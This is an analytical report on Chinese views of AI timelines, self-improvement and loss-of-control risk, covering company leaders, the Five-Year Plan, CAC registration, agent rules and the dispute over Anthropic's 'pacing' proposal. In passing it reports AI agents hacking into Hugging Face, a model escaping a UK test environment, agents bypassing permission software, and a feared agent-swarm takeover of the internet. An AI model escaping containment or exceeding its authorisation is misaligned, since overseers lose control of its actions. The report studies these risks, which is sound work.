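Laboratory staff judge the urgency of safety work partly by when they expect dangerous systems to arrive and how fast they expect those systems to improve. If they expect slow improvement, they can expect weaker systems to misbehave first, in ways that engineers can study before building stronger ones. They cannot count on having that time if they expect an intelligence explosion. As an illustration, suppose regulators need six months to respond to a new danger. In that time, AI would become about 1.4 times as capable if its capability doubled every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubled every month.

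When advanced AI will arrive and how fast it will then improve itself are separate questions. A person can believe that AGI will arrive within five years and that progress will stay gradual afterwards, or that AGI is decades away but superintelligence will follow within weeks. People who say that "Chinese timelines are longer" usually conflate the two questions.

Chan's version is mainly about speed. He writes that Chinese companies are also working on recursive self-improvement, but that because they have limited computing power and are progressing more slowly, they think they are still far from "takeoff", the point where the process outruns human control. American technology leaders believe it may be close. Chan thinks Chinese policymakers share their companies' outlook, but he names no founder or official who has said so. The founders' statements only partly fit his account.

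### What company leaders expect

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has come closest to predicting an intelligence explosion. At his company's annual technology conference on 24 September 2025, he called AGI inevitable and defined it as a system with human-level general cognition. He said AI would then advance to superintelligence, which would surpass people and keep improving itself. Afra Wang, who published the speech in English, considered it the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted the idea.

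Wu described three stages of AI development but gave no dates for them. AI first learns from what people have written, then assists them by using tools and writing code, and finally surpasses them. He thought the last stage would require two breakthroughs. AI would need raw data from the physical world instead of people's summaries of it, and it would have to learn by itself, rebuilding its own training systems and redesigning its own architecture. For example, he expected a superintelligence with all the data about cars to design a far better car than carmakers now do using customer surveys and meetings.

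The executive did not mention any danger. He spoke of a "moment of singularity" at which people would feel history accelerate, and of cured diseases and travel between the stars. So a Chinese executive can expect something like an intelligence explosion and simply look forward to it, and a belief that advanced AI is far off cannot explain that attitude.

Wu also had a commercial interest in what he said. ChinaTalk's editor, introducing Afra Wang's article, thought Wu sounded sincere but suspected that the rise in Alibaba's share price better explained the change of tone. Wang, who had just spent five weeks in China, described a "faith gap" there, in which people talk about AGI constantly without believing in it.

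Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek seems to believe in it. The main recent evidence is a leaked transcript of a four-hour online meeting with investors in DeepSeek's first outside fundraising, which the company completed in May 2026. Momentum Works (2026), which publishes a newsletter on Asia's digital economy, translated parts of the transcript and warned that Liang had not confirmed the recording. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported that the company suspended its next round days after the remarks spread online. The suspension makes the transcript more believable but doesn't confirm each sentence in it.

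One investor asked whether AGI would arrive without any critical point. Liang agreed that there would be none, but said the process was "non-linear" because AI can speed up the research that improves AI. Progress that accelerates in this way could still leave people too little time to respond, even without a critical point.

Liang thought the missing piece was continual learning, a model's ability to keep acquiring knowledge after training. He said nobody had yet found a method that worked. In the meantime, DeepSeek wanted each new model to be useful first to its own staff, so that they could build the next one faster. The models did this work only alongside people. He saw no limit to what larger language models could do and expected AI to go beyond existing human knowledge, as the Go program AlphaGo did when it played a move no human had seen.

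ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that the dangers of AGI never came up in Liang's four hours with investors, and that he did not sound as if he were racing against time. The investors asked the questions, so the omission reflects their interests as well as his. But Liang described the start of a self-improving loop as DeepSeek's fastest route to AGI, and apparently neither he nor the investors asked how anyone would stop it.

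Zhipu's leaders treat AGI as a definite engineering goal. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, said in Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO* that AGI has no authoritative definition, but that people will probably achieve it if they define it sensibly. He cited one common view, that AI becomes AGI when it reaches the average human level across many abilities. He would not say how long that might take, perhaps because, as he had just recalled, AI researchers were already promising general intelligence within 20 years before funding collapsed in the 1970s.

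In July 2026, TechNode (2026) reported that Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, had told employees in an internal letter to put AGI research ahead of quick commercial returns. His four priorities were long tasks, autonomous agents, "fully self-training" and "extreme safety governance". He also called mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its decisions, a major direction for safety research. On 13 September Zhipu said it would spend about 60% of the net proceeds from a $5 billion fundraising on its next GLM models and its self-training system, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*.

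That could be close to $3 billion for work that includes getting AI to train itself, which is hard to reconcile with the view that Chinese companies consider recursive self-improvement remote. Tang evidently also connected self-training with a need for more safety work. But a list of priorities doesn't show how much money each one will get, and by safety he may have meant reliability or compliance as much as preventing loss of control.

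Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, sounds more patient. He left OpenAI and joined Tencent in December 2025, and NDTV reports that he hopes to build a long-term organisation in China dedicated to AGI. In June 2026 he called AI "a long-term game" and said that in some ways the second half of the race was only just beginning. But Zheng and Liao report in *Tencent Pushes Back on AI Lag Criticism, Calling AI a ‘Long-Term Game’* that he was speaking at a Tencent event while the company was answering complaints that it had been slow. A company that is behind has an obvious reason to say the race is long. Neither remark predicts how quickly AI will improve itself.

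Zhu Song-chun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that language models are the right route to advanced AI. He has long argued that real intelligence handles large tasks with little data, whereas language models need enormous amounts of text. *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (Qian, 2026) describes the institute's work on AI that learns in the physical world among people and forms its own values from human examples. If Zhu is right, today's models will not become superintelligent however much code they write, but they could still escape control. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face through hacking skill and persistence, without the emotional and social abilities that Zhu considers essential.

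### AGI without superintelligence

Observers sometimes conclude that Chinese companies expect AGI but not superintelligence, and several of the companies' definitions of AGI stop at the human level. A model developer at Fudan University's Shanghai Forum defined AGI as an agent that passes generalised Turing tests, meaning it can pass for a person in sound and images as well as in text. Neither that definition nor the one Zhang Peng mentioned requires AI to outperform people. The speaker at the forum expected to reach AGI gradually, through five levels.

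But Wu's speech is a clear counterexample, and Liang's answer about AlphaGo is probably another. The distinction may also matter less than it seems. A system that matched an average person at everything would still have great advantages over that person, since its owner could run thousands of copies at once, none of which would need sleep. A company that expects such a system within a few years has most of the same reasons to think about control as one that expects superintelligence.

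Other executives may have kept quiet for political reasons. Wang traces their silence to 2020, when Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, publicly challenged China's regulators and a record share sale planned by Alibaba's affiliate Ant was suddenly called off. Regulators then moved against ride-hailing, education and e-commerce companies. Big companies stopped describing grand futures and began talking about compliance and stability. Some executives may therefore expect superintelligence but talk publicly only about useful products.

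### AGI in the Five-Year Plan

In its 15th Five-Year Plan (March 2026), the Chinese government said it would "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can also mean the much less ambitious "general-purpose AI". Qian thinks it was safe to read the term that way when Beijing used it in 2017, but argues that it no longer is, because general-purpose large models appear separately in the plan.

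Her reading of the term seems right, but "explore" is a cautious verb. The passage sets no date, and AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". Senior figures outside government have also argued that AGI is the wrong focus. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said that China wants AI to solve practical development problems, while Americans pursue AGI to answer philosophical questions about human and superhuman existence.

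The scientists who want AGI have had some access to the leadership. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed a Politburo study session chaired by Xi, as Gao Wen had before him. Zheng thinks AGI must not only process data but also sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust to them. In July 2025 he described systems that break a goal into tasks, act, and use the results to refine their own behaviour.

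Qian also finds the scientists' vocabulary in the plan, which encourages work on multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), agents, robots and "swarm intelligence". Ya-Qin Zhang had linked swarms of agents with AGI in a 2025 speech. Qian takes the shared vocabulary as a sign of the scientists' growing influence, though officials could have picked up such fashionable terms from many people. Either way, the plan shows that Beijing takes AGI seriously as a research goal, but nothing in it suggests that anyone there expects AI to improve itself so fast that people lose control of it.

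### Two ideas of how AI improves itself

The move from AGI to superintelligence could be "explosive", according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), particularly if AI systems can improve many of their own abilities without human help. American laboratories expect to start this process by automating programming. In January 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that within six to twelve months AI might do most or all of what software engineers do now. Anthropic would then use that AI to build the next generation of models, which would speed up progress further. Sam Altman of OpenAI has set 2028 as his target for a fully automated AI that builds its own successor.

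Qian finds a different idea among many Chinese scientists and executives, who expect AI to improve by acting in the physical world. Zhang Peng describes the process roughly as follows:

1. Developers build a "brain" that can use language, interpret images and make judgements about the physical world.
2. They give it hands and feet, so that it can act.
3. It uses a world model, a simulation of how its surroundings respond, to predict what its actions will do.
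4. It compares the results with what it wanted, learns from them and changes its own model.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua describes a longer sequence of similar steps, in which language models first interact with people, then agents interact with the virtual world, and finally robots interact with the physical one. He thinks genuine intelligence needs all three because thinking depends on a body and its surroundings.

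A loop of this kind would probably run much more slowly than one made only of software. A program can test many versions of its own code overnight, but a robot learning to fold shirts has to pick up every shirt. Companies can speed this up by using more robots, and Chinese local governments have paid for training camps where hundreds of them practise at once, but someone still has to build, power and repair them. People who think advanced AI will come this way have a fairly good reason to expect years of warning.

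Qian also suspects that China's chip shortage has shaped the theory. The shortage is a central obstacle if automated programming is the quickest way to AGI, but China's factories and robots become an advantage if AI has to learn in the physical world. She adds that Americans have the opposite incentive because they have plenty of chips and less manufacturing. Either theory could still be true, but neither side's preference for its own is good evidence about how fast AI will improve.

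Chinese opinion is also less united than this account suggests, as Qian acknowledges. Andrew Yao considers embodied AI crucial but expects large models to remain its foundation. Liang, the Chinese founder whom foreigners most associate with AGI, holds a view close to the American one. His leaked remarks indicate that he expects AI to learn to improve itself before it solves robotics, and he told investors that coding agents mattered most for now. ChinaTalk reports that he considers world models "irrelevant" to reaching higher levels of intelligence.

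Some Chinese organisations were working on using AI to develop better AI before their leaders talked about it. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute said its system fed records of agents' work straight back into training, and had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax, which other Chinese companies saw as purely commercial, claimed that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Qian points out that neither used the term recursive self-improvement. She thinks they were not hiding anything, since any company benefits from automating its programming, whatever it believes about AGI.

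By September 2026 Chinese researchers were openly discussing AI that improves itself. "The Last AI Built by Humans", a paper by researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions, describes five stages of self-improvement. At the first stage, AI carries out improvements that engineers have designed. At the next three, it chooses how to improve itself, then decides what new information it needs, then adapts after its release. At the last, it keeps refining the methods by which it improves. CNA reports that the researchers saw a relatively clear path in software engineering and much greater obstacles in robotics, which is a problem for the view that robots are the way forward.

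The researchers gave no timetable and said that genuine self-improvement would need strict safeguards, including verified test environments where people could check each update before using it. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* adds that the paper has not gone through peer review, and that they hoped self-improvement would reduce the rising cost of developing AI. They conceded that it might not, because each round could need too much computing power and human supervision to justify the gains.

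### How a chip shortage could slow the loop

An invented example shows why two laboratories with the same technology could expect different speeds. Suppose progress depends on how many experiments a laboratory completes each month. That number is the smaller of two limits, the experiments its researchers can run and the experiments its chips allow:

experiments = min(staff limit, chip limit)

Each laboratory starts with enough staff to run 80 experiments. AI then does so much of the research that the staff can run 800.

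| Laboratory | Chip limit | Experiments before | Experiments after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few chips | 100 | 80 | 100 | 1.25 times |
| Many chips | 400 | 80 | 400 | 5 times |

Before AI takes over the research, the two laboratories complete the same number of experiments, even though one has more chips. Afterwards, the laboratory with more chips runs four times as many experiments as the other. An engineer in the laboratory with few chips could therefore see little benefit from automated research and sensibly conclude that an intelligence explosion was far away, but would be wrong to assume that the other laboratory was also seeing little benefit.

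The example leaves out several things that would help the laboratory with few chips. AI might find ways to run experiments with fewer chips. If each needed half as many, the limit of 100 would become 200 and output would rise 2.5 times. AI might also choose more informative experiments, which would speed up progress even if the number of experiments did not rise. A lagging laboratory can also read its rivals' papers and train on their models' answers, without repeating all the experiments that produced them. Liang told investors that exploratory research uses very few chips and mostly needs ideas.

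AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a laboratory that uses many of them has fewer chips left for experiments. Data may be another limit. Liang said that DeepSeek's main shortfall was in high-quality labelled data, and that half of its core researchers were labelling data. He thought more money or chips would not speed this up much, but he expected Chinese companies to handle the problem fairly well within a year.

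Even with these additions, the example supports only part of Chan's explanation. It gives people at Chinese companies a reason to expect slow self-improvement in their own laboratories. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told the South China Morning Post, in the report CNA republished, that Chinese researchers are very good at getting performance out of scarce hardware. He added that the shortage does "still bite". But the hardware shortage doesn't slow laboratories in San Francisco, and an accident there could still affect China.

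### How Western forecasts compare

Westerners don't agree on a timeline either. Amodei and Altman give dates within a few years, while Peter Bentley, a professor at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AI producing ever better AI by itself was "nonsense". He argued that such a system would also have to improve its own hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. Zhang Bo and other Chinese advocates of robots hold a similar view.

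Surveyed researchers have given later dates than the executives. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task, without help, by 2047. The equivalent forecast for when machines could fully take over every occupation was 2116. The answers to these two similar questions are almost 70 years apart, which suggests that a difference of five or ten years between countries means little.

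An older survey by the same group contradicts the claim that Chinese timelines are longer. In 2016, the group asked machine learning researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 30 years (about 2046) among researchers with first degrees from Asia and 74 years (about 2090) among those with first degrees from North America.

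The survey is weak evidence about China today. Asia includes several other countries, many of the respondents who had studied there probably worked elsewhere, and the survey took place six years before ChatGPT. It also covered when AI would arrive, not how fast it would improve itself. But the results make it hard to argue that Chinese researchers expect advanced AI later because of a lasting difference in culture or education. If American executives now expect it sooner than Chinese executives do, they probably began to fairly recently, as their own models started to write code and carry out research.

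The fairest comparison would be between people in similar jobs, but there is little evidence for one. Among people who run companies, Amodei and Altman name years, while Wu, Liang and Zhang Peng did not name a year for AGI in the remarks described here, though each seems to think it is coming. The difference Chan describes is plausible for beliefs about how fast AI will improve itself, particularly among people who expect AI to learn through robots, but much less plausible for beliefs about whether AGI will arrive at all.

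Expecting advanced AI sooner would not necessarily make Chinese companies more careful. Many people in San Francisco and Washington believe that whoever first automates AI research will pull permanently ahead. A Chinese founder who came to agree would have a new reason to fear losing control of AI, but also a much stronger reason to hurry. Dean Ball, an American AI policy analyst, said in December 2025 that he was thankful China did not seem convinced of AGI's importance, because a country that came late to that belief might do dangerous things to catch up. Alibaba's Wu had already said in September that superintelligence was coming, and he presented the company's plan to invest 380 billion yuan over three years as preparation for it.

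## Why the government puts growth and other risks first

The Chinese government sets targets for AI use, pays for part of it and decides which models may reach the public. It has published warnings about loss of control, but most of its targets and binding rules concern economic growth, social order and national security.

### Development as a security goal

Chinese officials routinely mention development and security together. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September 2026 that Beijing gives them equal emphasis, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). An official at the Cyberspace Administration of China used the standard wording in the agency's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), saying that China had to "coordinate development and security".

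These statements do not establish which takes priority when the two conflict. A common saying in Party circles is clearer: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." According to the Carnegie Endowment, the AI scholar Zhang Linghan used it as the title of an analysis while China was softening its rules on generative AI.

The saying makes sense once anquan includes national security and public order. A country that relies on foreign chips can lose its supply, and one with weak cyber defences is exposed to foreign hackers. State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote in September that American models such as Mythos could pose serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure, CNA reported. Slow growth brings unemployment, which can lead to protests. Better Chinese AI might reduce all these dangers, so an official can regard helping Zhipu catch up as security work.

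Loss of control doesn't fit the doctrine that development makes China safer, because it becomes more dangerous as AI becomes more capable. An official who considers every kind of anquan (safety or security) together could conclude, perhaps correctly, that faster development makes China safer overall, but overlook that this one risk is growing. The doctrine doesn't always favour speed, though. In 2023 companies held back chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) finished its rules.

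### AI Plus

AI Plus is the government's campaign, announced in 2024, to spread AI through the economy. In July 2025, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment still called it a "policy meme", a rallying cry that gave no ministry a specific job. The following month the State Council (2025), the executive branch of the central government, issued a much more detailed document. It set a target for the "penetration rate" of AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but did not define that rate.

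The campaign covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. The NDRC, the economic planning agency, coordinates it, and every ministry and region has to adapt it to local conditions and produce "tangible results". Ministries have since written their own plans. According to CSET's translation of the manufacturing plan, officials want factories to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models, along with specialised models for every industrial sector. Liaoning, a province in the north-east, had already responded to the campaign with a plan for a 100-billion-yuan AI industry by 2027. According to Singer and Sheehan, provincial officials use such projects to attract investment and look competent.

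The last of the State Council's 14 numbered points covers safety. It mentions opaque models, invented facts and algorithmic bias, and calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but it sets no target. Provincial officials will therefore have to show their superiors that people are using agents, but they won't have to show that those agents can be reliably stopped.

Brookings describes AI Plus as a policy that steers companies towards wide adoption and physical products such as robots and cars, rather than a race to superintelligence. Most of that AI is probably too limited to escape human control. For much of the government, getting AI into factories and hospitals may well matter more than matching the best American model.

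### Does policy tighten when leaders feel strong?

Singer and Sheehan argue that Chinese leaders loosen AI rules when they think China is behind in technology and the economy needs help, and tighten them when they feel strong. They divide the years since 2017 into four periods.

| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
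| 2020 to late 2022 | Largely caught up | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies, rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer rules on generative AI, delay to a national AI law |
| From early 2025 | Confident, after DeepSeek's R1 | Weak | Uncertain |

The crackdown went well beyond AI. Regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and devastated the for-profit tutoring industry. Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition at the time, and until ChatGPT came out, many in the Party believed that strict rules would not hold the technology back.

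According to Singer and Sheehan, technological confidence and the economy rose and fell together until 2025. The first period they describe doesn't quite fit, because the economy was growing steadily while leaders thought China was behind in AI. Policy was loose in those years, which suggests that confidence about technology matters more to policy than growth does.

If so, policy should have tightened after DeepSeek released R1, and at first it did. Officials in Zhejiang reportedly screened the company's potential investors, and some of its staff reportedly handed over their passports. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* also found that DeepSeek's success had led the government to become more closely involved with the company.

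The events of 2026 are harder for the theory to explain. Mythos alarmed Beijing in April, and even Huawei's Xu later suggested in public that Chinese AI was behind. The theory predicts that such a loss of confidence would lead to looser rules, but regulators issued guidelines on agents, restricted companion chatbots and drafted a cybercrime law. A defender of the theory could reply that the leaders stayed confident whatever executives said. But outsiders can't observe leaders' confidence, so the same reply could be used to defend the theory against almost any result.

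A simpler explanation is that regulators act once a product has spread widely and caused visible trouble. Recommendation algorithms already had hundreds of millions of users when the CAC regulated them in 2022, and companion apps had boomed before the recent restrictions on them. These measures also don't limit how fast companies train stronger models, so the government could adopt them without giving up AI Plus. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) calls this combination of faster development and stronger security a familiar "dual-track playbook".

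Even if the theory is right, it gives only limited reason to hope that China will guard against loss of control once it catches up. When leaders felt strong in the past, they tightened their control over content and companies. In a DigiChina *Forum* discussion of Xi's July 2026 speech, one contributor was unsure whether the speech would bring more technical safety research or just tighter regulation of the industry.

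### How a company registers a model

A company must register a generative AI service with the CAC if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", a phrase broad enough to cover most public chatbots. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes roughly the following process:

1. The company writes a safety report of more than 100 pages about its training data and security measures.
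2. It compiles a list of at least 10,000 terms to block, covering 31 categories of risk such as political sensitivity, violence and discrimination.
3. It tests the model with a bank of questions, which the Wall Street Journal put at between 20,000 and 70,000. The model has to answer acceptably and refuse forbidden questions without also refusing ordinary ones.
4. It submits the results, and officials typically take two to five months to review them.

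Sheehan told ChinaTalk that companies also give the CAC accounts so its staff can try the model, but historically have not had to hand over the weights. A five-person start-up faces the same requirements as Alibaba, but it can pay a specialist to prepare the paperwork. Companies had made more than 6,000 filings by the time ChinaTalk described the system. Many cities make registration a condition of subsidies, so a company that passes the safety review may also qualify for cheap computing power.

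Sheehan says that companies spend the overwhelming majority of their testing time on political and social content. According to ChinaTalk, the CAC rarely stresses misalignment or weapons of mass destruction, and hasn't reacted much when leading Chinese models did badly on tests for these risks. Chinese law doesn't require companies to check whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*.

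A test for loss of control might give an agent a long task, order it to stop halfway, and check whether it stopped and gave an honest account of what it had done. A list of forbidden words would not test for this. Registration also comes too late for some of the worst cases, because companies register when they launch a service to the public. A laboratory could apparently use a powerful model internally, for instance to do AI research, without filing anything.

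### Which other risks get attention

Chen Yixin's September essay gives some idea of the security services' priorities. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in her Bloomberg column that his top concern was social stability, which deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" could ruin, and that cyber threats came second.

Regulators have imposed binding rules on deepfakes. Since January 2023 users of deepfake services have had to register under their real names, and since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content. Singer and Sheehan attribute these rules mainly to the Party's wish to control information. The rules presumably also make fraud harder, because the police can more easily trace a swindler who cloned someone's voice if the provider knows who its users are.

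The draft cybercrime law would require all companies to monitor and prevent the use of their models to write malicious code, which would go further than the CAC's order to MiniMax.

Emotional dependence on AI became a political issue partly because China's population is shrinking and its birth rate is at a record low. In a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors by a Chinese research centre, over 20% wanted to talk only to AI. The government has since banned features that create virtual relationships with minors, and ByteDance shut down the companion feature of its Doubao chatbot, The New York Times reported in October 2026.

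Singer says the Party becomes sensitive wherever technology might disrupt social stability, including in the job market, according to Antena 3's *„Este ca o căsnicie din care nu poți pleca”*, a Romanian version of the same report. In December 2025, authorities in Beijing published a ruling barring companies from firing employees because AI had replaced them, according to *Technological trade-offs*. But the state is also promoting the technology that threatens those jobs. Some economists think the state's policies might weaken the economy overall, PBS News' *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (2026) reports.

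Most of these harms have already affected large numbers of people, who can complain to officials. The CAC could also adapt methods it had developed for policing the internet, such as real-name registration and content labels. Loss of control has harmed few Chinese people so far, if any, and regulators have no established way to test for it.

### The agent rules as a partial exception

The guidelines on AI agents that the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued in May 2026 come closer to addressing loss of control, because they cover a system's actions as well as its output. According to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, they divide decisions into three kinds: those only the user can make, those the agent can make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent can make by itself. An agent must never go beyond what the user has authorised.

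A travel agent built this way might compare flights by itself but ask before paying for one. This would prevent many ordinary accidents. It would work less well with an agent that could bypass the software that asks for permission, so developers would also have to test for that.

The CAC official who explained the guidelines called them a concrete measure for carrying out AI Plus and repeated the 70% target. Regulators therefore seem to want controllable agents partly so that more people will use them. That is a reasonable motive for making agents safe, but it gives regulators little reason to study dangers that don't deter users.

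The guidelines are vague about what developers must achieve, but firmer rules may follow. China has begun drafting a mandatory national safety standard for agents, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI said would be the first in the world. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, CNA reported. If the standard makes companies test for that before release, China will regulate loss of control much more like content, with rules and not just advice.

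### Confidence in the off switch

Some observers think Chinese officials worry less about loss of control because the Party already controls so much else. The Straits Times wrote that Beijing could shut down a rogue AI and detain those responsible. The state has long policed the internet, and during the pandemic it locked down entire cities and tracked millions of residents. Afra Wang told The New York Times that the authorities could cut off a whole city's electricity or take away people's phones, and asked how anyone could convince the Party that something inside a computer was a threat.

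These reports don't quote an official making this argument. TC260, the standards committee, has also described AI escaping human control in all three versions of its framework, so officials can't be fully confident. But the belief has some basis, because the most capable models run in large data centres, which are hard to hide, and the Chinese state could probably close one faster than a government that needed a court order.

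A safety researcher would object that an off switch works only on computers within reach, and only after someone realises it is needed. After the attack on Hugging Face peaked, OpenAI took about a week to find evidence that its own agents were responsible. Harsh punishment might even delay such a discovery, since an engineer who expects prison for a rogue agent has a reason not to report an odd result.

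Chinese officials also can't switch off copies of an open-weight model abroad. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a testing environment of the UK's AI Security Institute in 2026, according to CNA. If the testers were outside China, as seems likely, Beijing could not have cut their power or arrested them. Chinese officials can't switch off American systems abroad either. China could disconnect from foreign networks to keep out a rogue American agent, but that would badly hurt its trade, and the agent might already have copied itself to Chinese computers.

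AI Plus would make shutting down AI systems more disruptive. If most factories, hospitals and government offices depend on AI agents by 2030, shutting them all down would be a national emergency. Officials might hesitate for hours or days while they checked whether a warning was real. The Covid lockdowns are a mixed precedent, because the state was able to impose them, but by late 2022 they had contributed to protests and a weak economy.

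### Cultural explanations

Some people trace the difference to culture. Liang Fang, who leads AI safety work at Concordia AI, cites the Chinese idea of the "unity of heaven and humanity", in which people are part of nature. On this view, AI also comes from nature, and people see it as something to coexist with rather than a creation that may turn against its maker, according to Vedomosti's *NYT* (2026), a Russian summary of a New York Times article. openDemocracy's *China’s AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* contrasts the killer robot of *The Terminator* with Chinese blockbusters based on Liu Cixin's novels, in which science and organised effort prevent extinction.

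Opinion polls are the main evidence that could support such claims, but they measure optimism without explaining it. In a Gallup survey, 93% of Chinese respondents said that AI would mostly help their country. Sinica's podcast interview *Afra Wang on Liangzhu, China’s Vibe-Coding Capital* (2026) raises the possibility that this optimism is sometimes closer to acceptance, or to a fear of missing out among people who can't protest against a data centre.

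The philosophical argument can also lead to the opposite conclusion. Zeng Yi starts from humanity's place among other living things too, but comparing people with ants makes him more afraid of superintelligence. The films are also ambiguous, because their audiences are evidently happy to imagine the end of the world. But the films seem to share a confidence that a well-organised society can prevent it, which is close to the belief in state control.

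Old cultural ideas about heaven and humanity can't easily explain why official warnings about loss of control became much stronger between 2024 and 2026, because such ideas don't change that quickly. Bequelin (2026) offers a historical explanation instead in *Shooting the Suns*, which is that China has long treated science as a main driver of development and state-building. People who have seen technology and living standards improve together have good reason to expect that to continue, whatever their philosophy. Because this expectation comes from experience, a serious accident could change it fairly quickly.

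## Distrust of American calls to slow down

The best-known calls to slow AI development come from the American companies that Chinese laboratories are trying to catch up with. One of them, Anthropic, has also lobbied to keep advanced chips out of China. A Chinese engineer or official can therefore take loss of control seriously and still suspect that a slowdown is meant to keep China behind. This suspicion became an open dispute in September 2026.

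### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for "pacing", or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. He wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about that summer because companies were using it to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also worried him. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

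He did not ask anyone to stop training models. He thought the 2023 proposals for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels would greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps, which he said companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

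1. AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check whether a company keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

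Amodei's passages about the American lead angered Chinese readers. Qian quotes him as writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because Chinese projects that had not slowed would otherwise overtake them. He therefore wanted to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he backed restrictions on chips and chip-making equipment, stronger protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its model on answers from another company's model.

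In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter to a Singapore newspaper, freelance policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci criticised Anthropic's CEO for using the terms "authoritarian", "grave danger" and "militarily existential". Falcucci thought it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after being described this way.

### The replies from China

On 13 September, Global Times, a nationalist state tabloid, called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook" and said its real aim was to hold back Chinese AI and exclude China from global governance, CNA reported. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* attributes the phrase to Xi Jinping, but it comes from the newspaper's editorial.

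The next day, after Altman and Elon Musk had endorsed Amodei's idea, China Daily called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It compared the three companies to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list, and added that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was less specific, saying that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt AI governance and serve nobody's interests.

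State Security Minister Chen Yixin's article probably wasn't one of these replies, though commentators often count it as one. It appeared in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine run by the CAC, on 12 or 13 September (reports differ), so Chen had very likely written it before Amodei published. In a passage ChinaTalk translated, he accused "certain countries" of exploiting their advantages in theory, model design and computing power. He said that, in the name of national security, they blacklisted foreign companies, controlled exports, monopolised technical standards and kept their models closed.

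His warning about Mythos and China's critical infrastructure appeared in the same article. He thus objected both that Americans deny China the means to build the best AI and that the AI they build for themselves threatens China. A slowdown that preserved the American lead would address neither complaint.

As reported, none of these replies denied that AI could escape human control, and Global Times argued that excluding China would make loss of control more likely. On the same day as China Daily's editorial, TC260 released version 3.0 of its safety framework, which warns of loss of control. China Daily writes mainly for foreigners, so its editorial is better evidence of how Beijing wanted to answer the Americans than of what Chinese regulators thought about the danger.

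### Why the suspicion is reasonable

The editorials were abusive, but their argument is fairly good. Anthropic was leading the market when it asked everyone to slow down. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, had just had two profitable quarters and was outcompeting OpenAI. A company in that position can benefit from a slower race because it has longer to sell its current models before a rival improves on them.

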